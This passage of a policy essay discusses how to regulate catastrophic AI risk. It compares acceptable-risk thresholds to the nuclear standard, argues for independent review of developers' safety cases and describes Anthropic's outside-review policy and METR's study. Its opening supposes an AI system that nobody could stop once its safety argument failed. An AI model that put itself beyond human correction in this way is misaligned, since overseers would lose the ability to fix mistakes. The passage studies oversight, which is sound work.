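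If nobody could stop an AI system once its safety argument turned out to be wrong, the developer would have to prove the system safe beforehand, because there would be no later chance to correct the mistake. The rule would also have to set a maximum acceptable risk. Under the nuclear standard of one failure in 10,000 years, a failure that killed everyone would mean 800,000 expected deaths a year. Someone who expects AI to save six million lives a year might accept that, but Kent, who objected to 120 expected deaths from a collider, would not. At present, no developer could show that it meets even the nuclear standard.

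An independent reviewer would have to check the developer's case whichever number a government chose. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, and the company decides whether both conditions apply. METR's study of Anthropic shows that outsiders can do this kind of work, but METR needed the company's cooperation.
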